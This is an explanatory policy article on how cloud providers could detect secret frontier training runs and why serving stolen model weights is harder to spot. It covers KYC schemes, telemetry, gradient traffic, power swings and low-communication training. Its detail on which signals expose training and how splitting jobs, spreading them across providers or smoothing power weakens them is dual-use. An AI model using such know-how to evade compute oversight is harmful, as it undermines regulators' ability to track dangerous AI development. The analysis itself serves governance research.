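# Why cloud customer screening detects large training runs more easily than distributed inference

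## What does a cloud provider know about its customers, and what is it asked to look for?

Cloud customer screening is the set of checks that a company renting out computers makes on its customers. Providers have always done some screening to make sure they get paid and to keep out fraudsters. Since the early 2020s, researchers and governments have proposed also using it to detect dangerous or illegal uses of rented AI chips, such as secretly training a very powerful model or running a stolen one. Providers are much better placed to detect secret training than the use of a stolen model, partly because of how AI models work and partly because of what providers record.

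### Chips, weights and rented machines

AI models run mostly on accelerators, which are processors designed for multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit). Each server holds several accelerators, and fast links called the interconnect join servers into a cluster. A data center houses the clusters with their power and cooling.

A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them with an input. A training run produces the weights. Software gives the model many examples, measures how far off each prediction is, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes weeks. Inference, or serving, comes afterward, when software uses the fixed weights to answer requests. Each complete running copy of the model is called a replica. An operator with more users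 starts more replicas, which don't need to communicate with each other.

Large clusters cost so much that many developers rent them. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies the computers and the customer decides which software runs on them. The provider doesn't run the customer's model or handle requests to it, unlike a company that sells access to a model through a chat website or programming interface.

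Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the work of gathering data and improving the methods. The thief needs only the architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These prices date from 2024 and will not hold today, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

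### Identity and activity

A cloud provider can screen customers by identity and by activity. Identity checks cover a customer's legal name, owners and source of money. Activity checks cover how many chips the customer is using, for how long, and for what type of job. The two checks use different records and fail in different ways. A front company with genuine papers passes an identity check whatever it does next. An activity check can flag a suspicious job even when the name on the account is false, but only if the forbidden activity looks different from the permitted ones.

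*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed study of the information cloud providers hold about their customers. It argues that providers could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering, and examines how much of the necessary information they already hold. The study drew on the published privacy policies of large and small providers, including Amazon and Google, and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes the findings.

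| Level | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Potentially, much of it |
| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
| Server | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
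| Job | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not arise |

Providers rely mostly on account records to establish who a customer is, but these are the records a customer can most easily falsify, because the customer supplies many of them. For customers who rent at very large scale, Heim and colleagues suggested borrowing banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can involve commissioning an intelligence report on a company and whoever ultimately controls it. They thought this was manageable because there are few such customers.

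A cloud provider knows from its own billing records which machines a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate how much computing the customer could have done. A customer who rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours. The provider multiplies these by the chip's peak speed and an assumed rate of use to get an estimate in FLOP, the floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) that engineers count to measure the size of a job. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The estimate is an upper limit for any one job, since it is the same whether the customer used the machines for one training run, several small ones or answering users' requests.

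To learn more about the type of job, a provider needs telemetry, the routine measurements of the hardware in the cluster and server rows. How much it can gather depends on the contract. Often the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of management software beneath the customer's own system, and can take readings from there. Under a "bare metal" contract, the customer controls all the software on the server, so the provider has difficulty measuring how busy each chip is, but it still runs the network and can follow traffic between machines.

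The interviewees said that they often collect such measurements already and use them to understand customers' jobs and tune their services. Research that Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published about their own clusters suggests the same, but six interviews are too few to establish how common the practice is across the industry. Mistakes also matter less in tuning, where a wrong guess slightly reduces efficiency, than in reporting to a regulator, where it means accusing an innocent customer. Inferring the type of job from such data, known as workload classification, has worked well on laboratory data, though Heim and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over unchanged to a working cloud.

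### What stays out of sight

The last row of the table matters most for stolen models. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code, data or weights. They own the machines, so this privacy depends partly on their promise as well as on technical limits. Standard terms of service allow a provider to open customer data with permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels it, and internal audits track which employees do so. Customers pay for this privacy because a provider that read their files would see the trade secrets of AI companies, including some of its competitors.

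Some providers go further and sell "confidential computing," in which the chip hides code and data from the provider's own staff. Heim and colleagues suggested that the same hardware could let a customer prove a chosen fact about its job, such as which data it trained on, without revealing anything else. They noted that nobody had fully validated such proofs in production. The proofs would also require the customer's cooperation.

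Training repeatedly rewrites the model's weights in the accelerator's memory, while inference leaves them unchanged. A provider that could observe those writes could tell almost directly which job was running, but Heim and colleagues listed this observation as "not currently possible" in 2024. Providers therefore have to rely on indirect signs such as the size of the order, the wiring between servers, and patterns in power use and network traffic.

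On that basis, the paper concluded that detecting that a customer is training or serving a model at large scale was "likely feasible." It also concluded that a provider could not determine which model a customer is serving without seeing code or data, and so could not cut off service to one particular model. A provider might therefore be able to tell that a customer is running inference on several hundred accelerators without knowing whose model it is.

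### Why the first proposal looked for training

Customer screening by AI cloud providers is an idea borrowed from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who its clients are and who owns or controls them. Microsoft called for something similar for AI in 2023. Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a version for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They were partly responding to a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment, whereas an exporter cannot disable a chip it has shipped.

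Under the proposed scheme, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, its directors, and the names, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or holds at least 25 percent. The provider would check these against official registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would then continue to monitor the customer. Reasons to report a customer to the government would include appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, having unclear funding, connecting from IP addresses in a country of concern, and requesting far more computing than the leading models of the day had needed.

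All this would apply only to customers whose computing exceeded a set amount, called a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the FLOP used to train GPT-4. They expected the most dangerous new abilities to appear first in the models that took the most computing to train, so a high threshold would cover the developers who mattered and exempt almost everyone else. GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million (RAND's later figure is higher), and customers spending that much could afford to comply. Providers could apply the rule without reading customers' data because they already bill by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim argued that a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would produce too much information to be useful.

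A customer can avoid a threshold by splitting a large job into smaller ones that each stay below it. Bank customers did this when US law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and the practice became known as structuring. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information so that they could recognize one customer behind several accounts, but noted that US antitrust law might prevent such sharing.

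The paper leaves inference out of its scope, though it adds that overseeing inference might become a policy tool later. This was sensible for the paper's purpose, but it also affected what the scheme would detect. The paper's example of suspicious use is a customer that declared it would only run a model but whose usage suggests training. A customer that says it will run a model and then does so gives no such signal, regardless of who owns the model.

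Some inference customers would cross the threshold anyway, because a running total of chip-hours grows at the same rate whatever the chips are doing. Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, with most using far less computing and a handful using far more. That is plausible for companies that build models, since the largest training runs need many times the computing of ordinary ones. But a company that serves a model rents as many accelerators as its users require, which could be almost any number.

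### The stolen model on rented chips

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. These leaks were public, so they show that weights can escape but provide little evidence of how a thief would use a copy kept private. The RAND study identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. The study considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state agencies.

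*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), builds on that framework and compares weights with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. Weights are easier to protect because a company can isolate them on a few guarded servers. But because they are all in one file, a single successful copy takes the whole model, and access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make it.

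Suppose a criminal group or a foreign agency has such a copy but no suitable chips. It sets up a company, or uses an existing one that trades normally, and opens an account with an IaaS provider. It orders accelerators, uploads the weights and starts as many replicas as it needs, either for its own staff or for paying users who may not know where the model came from. The provider has a company name, a payment record, a hardware order, hours of use, power readings and traffic figures. It meters data moving in and out, so it can tell that a very large file arrived, but it does not see what was in the file.

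With an unreported training run, the regulator cares about a very large amount of computing spent on one type of job, which is close to what the provider already measures. Running a stolen model is an offense because of where the weights came from, and no row of the table records that. Identity checks might still catch the thieves if they are careless about their front company or already appear on a government list. Activity checks have to find something unusual in how the model is run.

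Many companies legitimately rent accelerators to serve open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for others to run. Which of the provider's observations, if any, would differ between the thief and one of these companies if both had the same chips and a similar number of users?

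## Why is a large training run conspicuous to the company renting out the chips?

A training run repeats one short cycle, called a step, from start to finish. At ten seconds a step, a 90-day run has about 780,000 steps. Most of what a provider can notice from outside results from what the chips do in each step.

### One training step

A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the software turns a batch of text into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, layer by layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually followed and calculates the loss, a single number that measures the error.

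The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A model with 70 billion weights therefore has 70 billion gradients.

One small group of chips would take far too long to get through all the text, so developers run many copies of the model in parallel and give each copy a different part of the batch. Each copy computes a different gradient, so the copies exchange their gradients over the interconnect and average them. The optimizer, the part of the software that changes the weights, then uses the average to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. All the copies now have the same new weights, and the next step begins.

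The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. In a layer with weight matrix W and inputs X, the forward pass computes the outputs Y = WX, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. The backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and computes two products that each take as much arithmetic as WX. GXᵀ gives the gradients of the weights, which the optimizer needs, and WᵀG gives the gradient with respect to X, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward pass. Training therefore takes six operations per weight for each token, two forward and four backward, or about three times as many as running the model forward.

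Engineers estimate the total computation in a training run as C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls this the standard formula and lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text under the formula. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, including the weight update, which happens once per step rather than once per token.

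A training run is conspicuous because all its arithmetic belongs to one job, and step 501 cannot start until every copy of the model has finished step 500. A company serving a model handles many small, unrelated requests. The factor of three in arithmetic per token would not expose a training run by itself, because a company serving the same model could do just as much arithmetic by processing three times as many tokens.

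### Many chips, close together, for weeks

Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days, if the chips reached 34 percent of their peak speed. At that rate, a thousand chips would take nearly 15 years, so a developer who wants the model while it is still competitive has to rent tens of thousands of chips at once.

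The largest recent runs have passed that number. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check on that claim. Strong models can also come from much smaller runs. Microsoft AI (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion weights. Microsoft trained the base version on 8,192 GPUs at one site. It reported 51 hours of overhead and 90 percent useful running time for the main phase, which implies that the phase lasted about three weeks. A provider would still notice a customer who wanted 8,192 of its newest chips in one block.

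The chips also have to sit close together. Every copy of the model waits for the exchange of gradients, so the slowest chip limits the speed of all the others. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 GPUs. If the power system slows even one GPU, the others in the job idle until it catches up, so Meta's software slows all the GPUs on an overloaded circuit by the same amount.

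Meta built the site's network around this kind of job. Each GPU has 800 Gbit/s on a "back-end" network that carries only traffic between GPUs, and 200 Gbit/s on an ordinary network for everything else. Groups of 72 GPUs share still faster links. A customer planning a large training run will ask a cloud provider for something similar. The provider assigns the machines, so it knows from its own records, without telemetry, which ones have high-speed connections to each other.

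Each training step depends on the one before, so a developer cannot split the steps between two sites and run them at the same time. Developers usually reserve the chips day and night until the model is finished. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier-scale run to use its chips at a fairly constant level while exchanging little data with the internet.

Reservations have been getting longer. A comment from the research group Epoch AI under the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* said that run length had grown by around 30 percent a year over the past decade, with recent large runs often taking up to 90 days. Epoch AI has also argued that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, because by then a developer who had waited for better chips and methods could overtake one who started early. Its trend for frontier language models reaches that limit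 around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029), while the comment's simpler extrapolation reaches it at the end of the decade. Microsoft's three-week run suggests that duration varies a great deal even among strong models, so a provider that looked only for three-month reservations would miss some of them.

### How much traffic the gradients make

The amount of data the copies exchange is easy to estimate. The numbers below are illustrative and were not measured on a real cluster.

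Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights and stores each gradient in 2 bytes. Each copy of the model then produces 140 GB of gradients per step. If a step takes ten seconds, sending those gradients once requires an average of 14 GB per second, or 112 Gbit/s.

How much data each copy sends depends on the number of copies. In a common method, each copy adds up one share of the gradients for all the copies, then sends the others the totals for that share. With two copies, each sends 70 GB of raw gradients and then 70 GB of totals, or 140 GB per step. With many copies, both amounts approach 140 GB, so each copy sends nearly 280 GB per step, or 224 Gbit/s. Each copy therefore sends roughly 110 to 220 Gbit/s on average, and receives as much.

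That would not strain a network like Meta's, where a copy spread over 16 GPUs would have 12,800 Gbit/s available. But chips waiting for gradients are not computing, so developers pay for enough capacity to finish the exchange in a small part of the step. If the exchange took one second, each copy would send at 1,100 to 2,200 Gbit/s for that second and then very little for the next nine. Every server would have this burst at about the same moment, thousands of times a day. Developers can overlap the exchange with computation, which spreads the burst out but does not reduce the total amount of data sent.

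Most large runs divide the model up further, which changes the figure. In fully sharded training, each chip stores only a slice of the weights. It collects the rest from other chips, layer by layer, in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, then sends its gradients to the chips that own the matching slices. These three transfers of about 140 GB per step require roughly 340 Gbit/s, and in the simplest version that figure applies to every chip instead of every copy of the model. Some of this traffic stays on the short links inside a server and never reaches the provider's network.

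Developers can also split the calculation itself, by dividing each layer's weights among neighboring chips or assigning successive layers to different servers. Total traffic between copies stays at 110 to 220 Gbit/s, but the chips within each copy now also exchange intermediate results throughout each step.

A mixture-of-experts model produces far more traffic for the same amount of arithmetic. It contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion weights and uses 35 billion per token. The arithmetic depends on the 35 billion, but the gradients cover the whole trillion because a large batch has enough tokens to reach every expert. At 2 bytes per weight, the gradients total 2 TB per step. Under the same ten-second assumption, each copy would send 1,600 to 3,200 Gbit/s while doing half as much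 arithmetic per token as the 70-billion-weight model. In practice, developers avoid much of this gradient traffic by spreading the experts over many chips and sending the tokens to them, which replaces some of it with a many-to-many exchange of intermediate results at each layer.

In all of these versions of training, the chips send each other large amounts of data on a regular schedule, whereas a serving replica has no gradients to send to other replicas.

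### Swings in power use

A chip waiting for data uses much less electricity than one that is computing, so power use also rises and falls with each training step. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report in *EasyRider* that an H100's power use falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. They estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs could go from 35 megawatts to 7 and back. In the rack-level recording they used to test their equipment, the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart. Pauses for other reasons, such as a fault or a restart, come every few minutes and are harder to predict.

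These swings are large enough for electric utilities to notice. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) cites a year of grid measurements by the utility Dominion that contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one swing every two and a half seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that inference may cause smaller swings because fewer servers may work in step, but it does not include measurements comparing inference with training.

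Whether a provider sees the swings depends on how often it reads its meters. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports power readings taken once a minute from a single server with eight H100s. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle. While training a model built on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, it drew a median of 7.92 kW and a maximum of 8.42 kW, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. During a stress test that only kept the GPUs busy, it drew a median of 7.97 kW.

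At one reading a minute, training looked like a steady heavy load and could not be distinguished by its median reading from a stress test that trained nothing. Other training jobs used less power. An image classifier that processed its pictures in small batches kept the GPUs only 36 percent busy and drew 4.68 kW. The whole experiment ran on one server, so it did not include the largest swings, which happen when servers wait for each other.

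Ardestani and colleagues describe finer telemetry at Meta, where power supplies average their readings over one second and a system logs the result every few seconds. Records like these should show dips 22 seconds apart but would blur a cycle of two and a half seconds.

Data center operators are also working to remove the swings, because they can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. Southern Company, another utility, limits how much a site's power use may fluctuate at these frequencies. Jensen and colleagues built a battery and filter for each rack, so that the power drawn from the building and the grid changes only gradually. Meta runs extra calculations on each GPU to fill the gaps in its power use, which eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3 percent.

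A battery outside the rack hides the power swings from the building's meters, but a sensor between the battery and the rack would still record them. Meta's method flattens the power use of the GPU itself, so no power meter shows the dips. Neither method changes the traffic between servers. A customer with nothing to hide could also have a flat power curve, so the curve is weak evidence of concealment.

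Even a strong power signal cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

### Saving the work

A job that runs on thousands of machines will have failures, and because the copies work in step, one failure can stop them all. Kannan Raj, a network architect at Oracle, told an industry conference that a single event can send a run back to its last checkpoint, according to RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue from that point. Microsoft's run spent 6.5 hours repeating steps after returning to earlier checkpoints.

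Checkpoints are much larger than the finished model because they typically store two running averages of past gradients along with each weight. At 4 bytes per number, the 70-billion-weight model from the example above would need 840 GB per save. The provider can see these saves only if the customer writes them to the provider's storage or sends them across its network. They would then appear as transfers of nearly the same size at regular intervals throughout the run. A serving replica reads its weights when it starts and has no reason to write them back.

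### Why the provider can ask before the run starts

A customer who wants this much hardware has to negotiate a contract with the provider's sales staff, probably months ahead. Using Heim and colleagues' figures, 60,000 chips for 90 days is about 130 million chip-hours, which would cost around $260 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The provider also has to clear a block of neighboring machines, make sure the power and cooling can support them at full load, and agree with the customer on what happens when parts fail.

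As Heim and colleagues noted, few customers rent enough chips for a large training run, and some of them are well known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Because there are so few of these customers, a provider can ask each one what it plans to train.

A sales team can also turn a customer away before any training takes place, whereas a provider that relies on telemetry learns about a run after it has begun. Customers can lie, but a false declaration at least gives the provider a specific claim to check against what the machines do.

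A customer that orders a cluster large enough for a big training run may use it for something else. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta's cluster can run either training or inference, and that the company planned its power supply around pretraining, the main phase of training, because pretraining makes the heaviest demands. The largest companies serving models may also want clusters of this kind. Reinforcement learning, a later phase that mixes training with a great deal of inference, makes the two uses even harder to tell apart.

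None of this applies to a company that trains on its own machines, as Meta does, because it has no cloud provider to question it.

### Training with less communication

The signs described so far assume that the copies exchange gradients at every step. The copies don't do this in DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a family of methods that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023.

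*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes the procedure. Each group of machines, which may be in a different city, starts with the same weights and trains its own copy separately for a fixed number of steps. The groups then average the changes in their weights, apply the result as one large update, and repeat the process from the new shared weights. Exchanging data every 100 steps cuts the traffic between groups by a factor of 100. For the 70-billion-weight example, traffic would fall from 110–220 Gbit/s per copy to 1.1–2.2 Gbit/s.

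In published tests with up to eight copies, models trained with DiLoCo predicted text about as well as models trained the ordinary way, even when each exchange took several seconds. According to the same paper, researchers had mostly compared these prediction scores and paid less attention to how well the models performed on tasks.

Later versions reduced the waiting. According to Rahman, Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which the groups don't wait for each other, so a run can survive the loss of some machines and mix different types of chip. Other researchers have compressed the data the groups exchange. The largest finished run in Rahman's account, Covenant-72B, compressed it 146-fold with negligible loss of quality and spent 94.5 percent of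 its time computing. Covenant-72B is good evidence that the method works on the open internet at a useful scale, but weaker evidence about the largest models, because its 72 billion weights make it less than a fifth the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

The main drawback of training across separate sites is lower efficiency. Copies of the model that train separately drift apart, and their average can be worse than any one of them. Rahman used published experiments to build a simulator that combines this loss with smaller ones of 2 to 10 percent from exchanging data less often and about 1 percent from compression. The simulated runs kept about 80 percent of their efficiency with two sites, 60 percent with seven and 37 percent with 34. At 37 percent, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many chip-hours to get the same result.

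These figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. Rahman says the true cost could be lower, because his assumptions are mostly pessimistic and larger models should lose less from drift. He concludes that rules on AI cannot rely on large training runs always needing one large cluster.

### Linking data centers into one cluster

The biggest developers are spreading their runs across sites for a different reason. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that some clusters need more power and cooling than one data center can provide, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect several. The industry calls this "scale-across." According to Raj, the distances range from 10 kilometers to thousands.

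This approach keeps the heavy traffic and requires paying for fiber to carry it. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* describes two data centers 83 kilometers apart that WhiteFiber, a cloud company, joined into a single GPU cluster. DriveNets sold the network equipment, so it is describing its own product. The distance is not much of an obstacle, since light crosses 83 kilometers of fiber in about 0.4 milliseconds and a training step may last several seconds. Rahman also cites a hypothetical design from 2025, in which Sevilla and Troynikov calculated that it is technically feasible to join 23 large data centers, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

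Linked data centers and low-communication training have very different effects on what a provider can see:

| Sign of training | Data centers joined by fast fiber | Distant sites that rarely exchange data |
|---|---|---|
| Many chips at once | Remains, across the linked sites | Total rises with lost efficiency, but each site has only a share |
| Chips side by side | Remains inside each building | Remains inside each site if a copy needs several servers |
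| Heavy traffic between servers | Remains, and adds a heavy load on the fiber | Remains inside each site; falls a hundredfold or more between sites |
| Long reservation | Remains | Remains, and may lengthen |
| Swings in power use | Remain unless the operator smooths them | Remain at each site, but need not coincide |
| Regular checkpoints | Remain | Remain somewhere, though not every site has to save the whole run |

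If anything, fast fiber makes training more conspicuous, because someone has to lease or lay the cable and the companies at both ends know what it is for.

Low-communication training mainly hides the traffic between sites. Each site still runs forward and backward passes around the clock and, if the model is too large for one server, still exchanges gradients and intermediate results among its own machines. But each site needs a smaller order of chips, and a provider that would certainly question a customer asking for 60,000 chips might not question one asking for a few hundred. If the sites also belong to different companies, no single provider sees the whole run, and the providers would have to compare records to recognize it.

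## What does serving a finished model look like to the same company?

Splitting a training run among distant sites wastes chip-hours, but a company that serves a finished model can put every copy in a different city with almost no loss of efficiency, because the copies don't depend on one another. A cloud provider therefore has much less to notice, at least until the service becomes very large.

### From prompt to reply

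Serving starts when a server copies the model's weights from storage into the memory of its accelerators. The weights stay there until the operator shuts down that copy of the model or installs a new version.

When a user sends a question, software divides the text into tokens and the accelerators run a forward pass over all of them at once, a phase engineers call prefill. No backward pass follows. The software uses the last layer's probabilities to pick the first token of the reply.

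The second phase, decode, produces the rest of the reply one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so each needs its own forward pass, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes.

In every pass, the model's attention layers compare the newest token with the earlier ones. For each earlier token, they use a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the new one, and a value, which holds the information to carry forward. Both are lists of numbers that do not change once computed, so the software keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them in every pass. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "key-value," and it grows with each token of the conversation.

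Prefill handles thousands of tokens together, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can multiply. Decode does little arithmetic per pass but still has to read the weights from memory, so a chip with a single user spends most of its time waiting for data. Operators avoid this by batching many conversations into the same pass, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. With continuous batching, a new request joins the group as soon as there is room.

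*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports how much batching helped when one server ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The server produced 89 tokens per second for a single user and a total of 1,327 per second for 64 users, 15 times as many. Each of the 64 users still received about 21 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

### Why the copies can sit anywhere

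A reply depends on the weights, the user's text and the KV cache for that conversation. Every replica of the model has the same weights, and any replica can rebuild a lost cache by running prefill on the text again. A load balancer sends each request to a replica with room for it, which can be in a different building, country or company's data center. If one replica fails, only its users lose their replies in progress and have to ask again, whereas one failure in an ordinary training run can stop thousands of machines.

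The replicas don't need to run on the same kind of chip. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes software for inference jobs that don't need immediate answers. The software runs them on spare GPUs of different types, which the cluster can take back at any time, and it cut one application's running time by 98.1 percent. Ordinary training would perform badly on machines that differ in speed and can become unavailable without notice.

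Operators sometimes share data between replicas to save work. Many users' prompts begin with the same text, so a service can keep the KV cache for that text on disk and let several replicas read it. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a blog's copy of figures that DeepSeek released, reports that 56.3 percent of input tokens over 24 hours in February 2025 were already in such a cache. Sharing reduces costs, but a replica without access to the cache can still answer every request.

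### The hardware for one copy

The memory on the chips sets the minimum size of a replica. An operator needs at least

chips = (size of the weights + working memory) ÷ memory per chip,

rounded up. The working memory is mostly the KV cache, plus some space for intermediate results.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, but DeepSeek does. Its V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by three to six months.

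DeepSeek stores the expert weights, which make up nearly all of the model, at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Most of the remaining weights take one byte each, so the whole file is somewhat more than 800 GB.

The baseline for working memory in DeepSeek's report is a common design in which each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes, so each layer needs 4,096 bytes per token. A model with 60 layers (an assumed round number) would need about 250 kB per token, or 250 GB for a conversation of a million tokens. DeepSeek compresses this to about 2 percent, or 5 GB, so forty such conversations would take about 200 GB. Shorter conversations compress less well but are much smaller to begin with.

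The weights and cache together need about 1,000 GB of memory. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has about 180 GB of usable memory, so six chips would be enough, and the standard server has eight. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured V4-Pro on eight-chip B200 and B300 servers.

A replica has fit in one server for years, even as models have grown. In 2023, Microsoft engineers ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on eight GPUs in one server. V4-Pro has nine times as many weights but also fits on eight chips, because each chip has more memory and each weight takes up less of it.

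Smaller models need less hardware. The test with 64 users ran DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, on only four AMD accelerators of a type introduced in 2021. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the base version of this newer model matches V4-Pro in the company's own tests while using far fewer weights per token and a much smaller KV cache. Independent tests may not agree, but the trend is making it easier to run a strong model on little hardware.

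Leading closed models may be larger than V4-Pro, and a thief would have to work with whatever format the weights came in. A model with 8 trillion weights at one byte each would still fit into about 45 B200s, plus a few more for the cache. That is fewer chips than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks holds.

The rent is small too. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* lists rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per hour for a B300, which has more memory than a B200. At the top price, an eight-chip server costs about $17,000 a month. By comparison, renting the chips for the training run in the previous section would cost around $260 million.

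### Almost nothing leaves the building

A serving replica sends out text, which takes up very little space. A busy server might produce 10,000 tokens a second; DeepSeek's servers averaged about 8,600 in its February 2025 figures. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 40 kB of text per second, or 0.32 Mbit/s. Each copy of the 70-billion-weight model in the previous section had to send 110 to 220 Gbit/s of gradient data, at least 340,000 times as much.

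Real services send more than the bare text because the software usually transmits each token in its own message, with labels and formatting. If that comes to 300 bytes per token, the server sends 24 Mbit/s, still thousands of times less than the gradient traffic.

DeepSeek's entire service received 608 billion tokens in those 24 hours and produced 168 billion. At 4 bytes per token, the text averages about 290 Mbit/s in both directions combined, which a fast home internet connection could carry.

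For a small deployment, the weights are probably the largest transfer ever to cross the provider's outside connection. V4-Pro's weights take up 800 GB, equal to about 230 days of text from a server producing 10,000 tokens a second, and they arrive in about 11 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link. Customers who move training data, video or scientific measurements also make transfers this large, and the provider sees only the size.

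### Power that follows the users

A serving cluster's power use depends on what its users are doing. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts a GPU's power use at 80 to 90 percent of its rated maximum while it reads prompts (prefill) and 40 to 60 percent while it generates output (decode). Continuous batching mixes the two phases, so power use at any moment depends mostly on how many requests are in progress and whether the chip is reading new prompts. When the researchers ran a small model on an H100 with one request arriving every four seconds on average, each large change in power coincided with a request starting or finishing.

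In a training run, these changes happen on every chip at once. Serving replicas have different users, so one server may be processing a long prompt while its neighbor finishes a reply, and the highs and lows partly cancel out. SemiAnalysis's *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* describes the same unsynchronized load from the many small models that rank advertisements and posts at Meta.

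In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), Patel, Choukse and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, measured the power use of whole rows of servers in working clusters every two seconds. At their peaks, training clusters came within about 3 percent of the power available to them, while inference clusters stayed about 21 percent below it. The team calculated that an operator could install 30 percent more inference servers on the same supply with little loss of speed.

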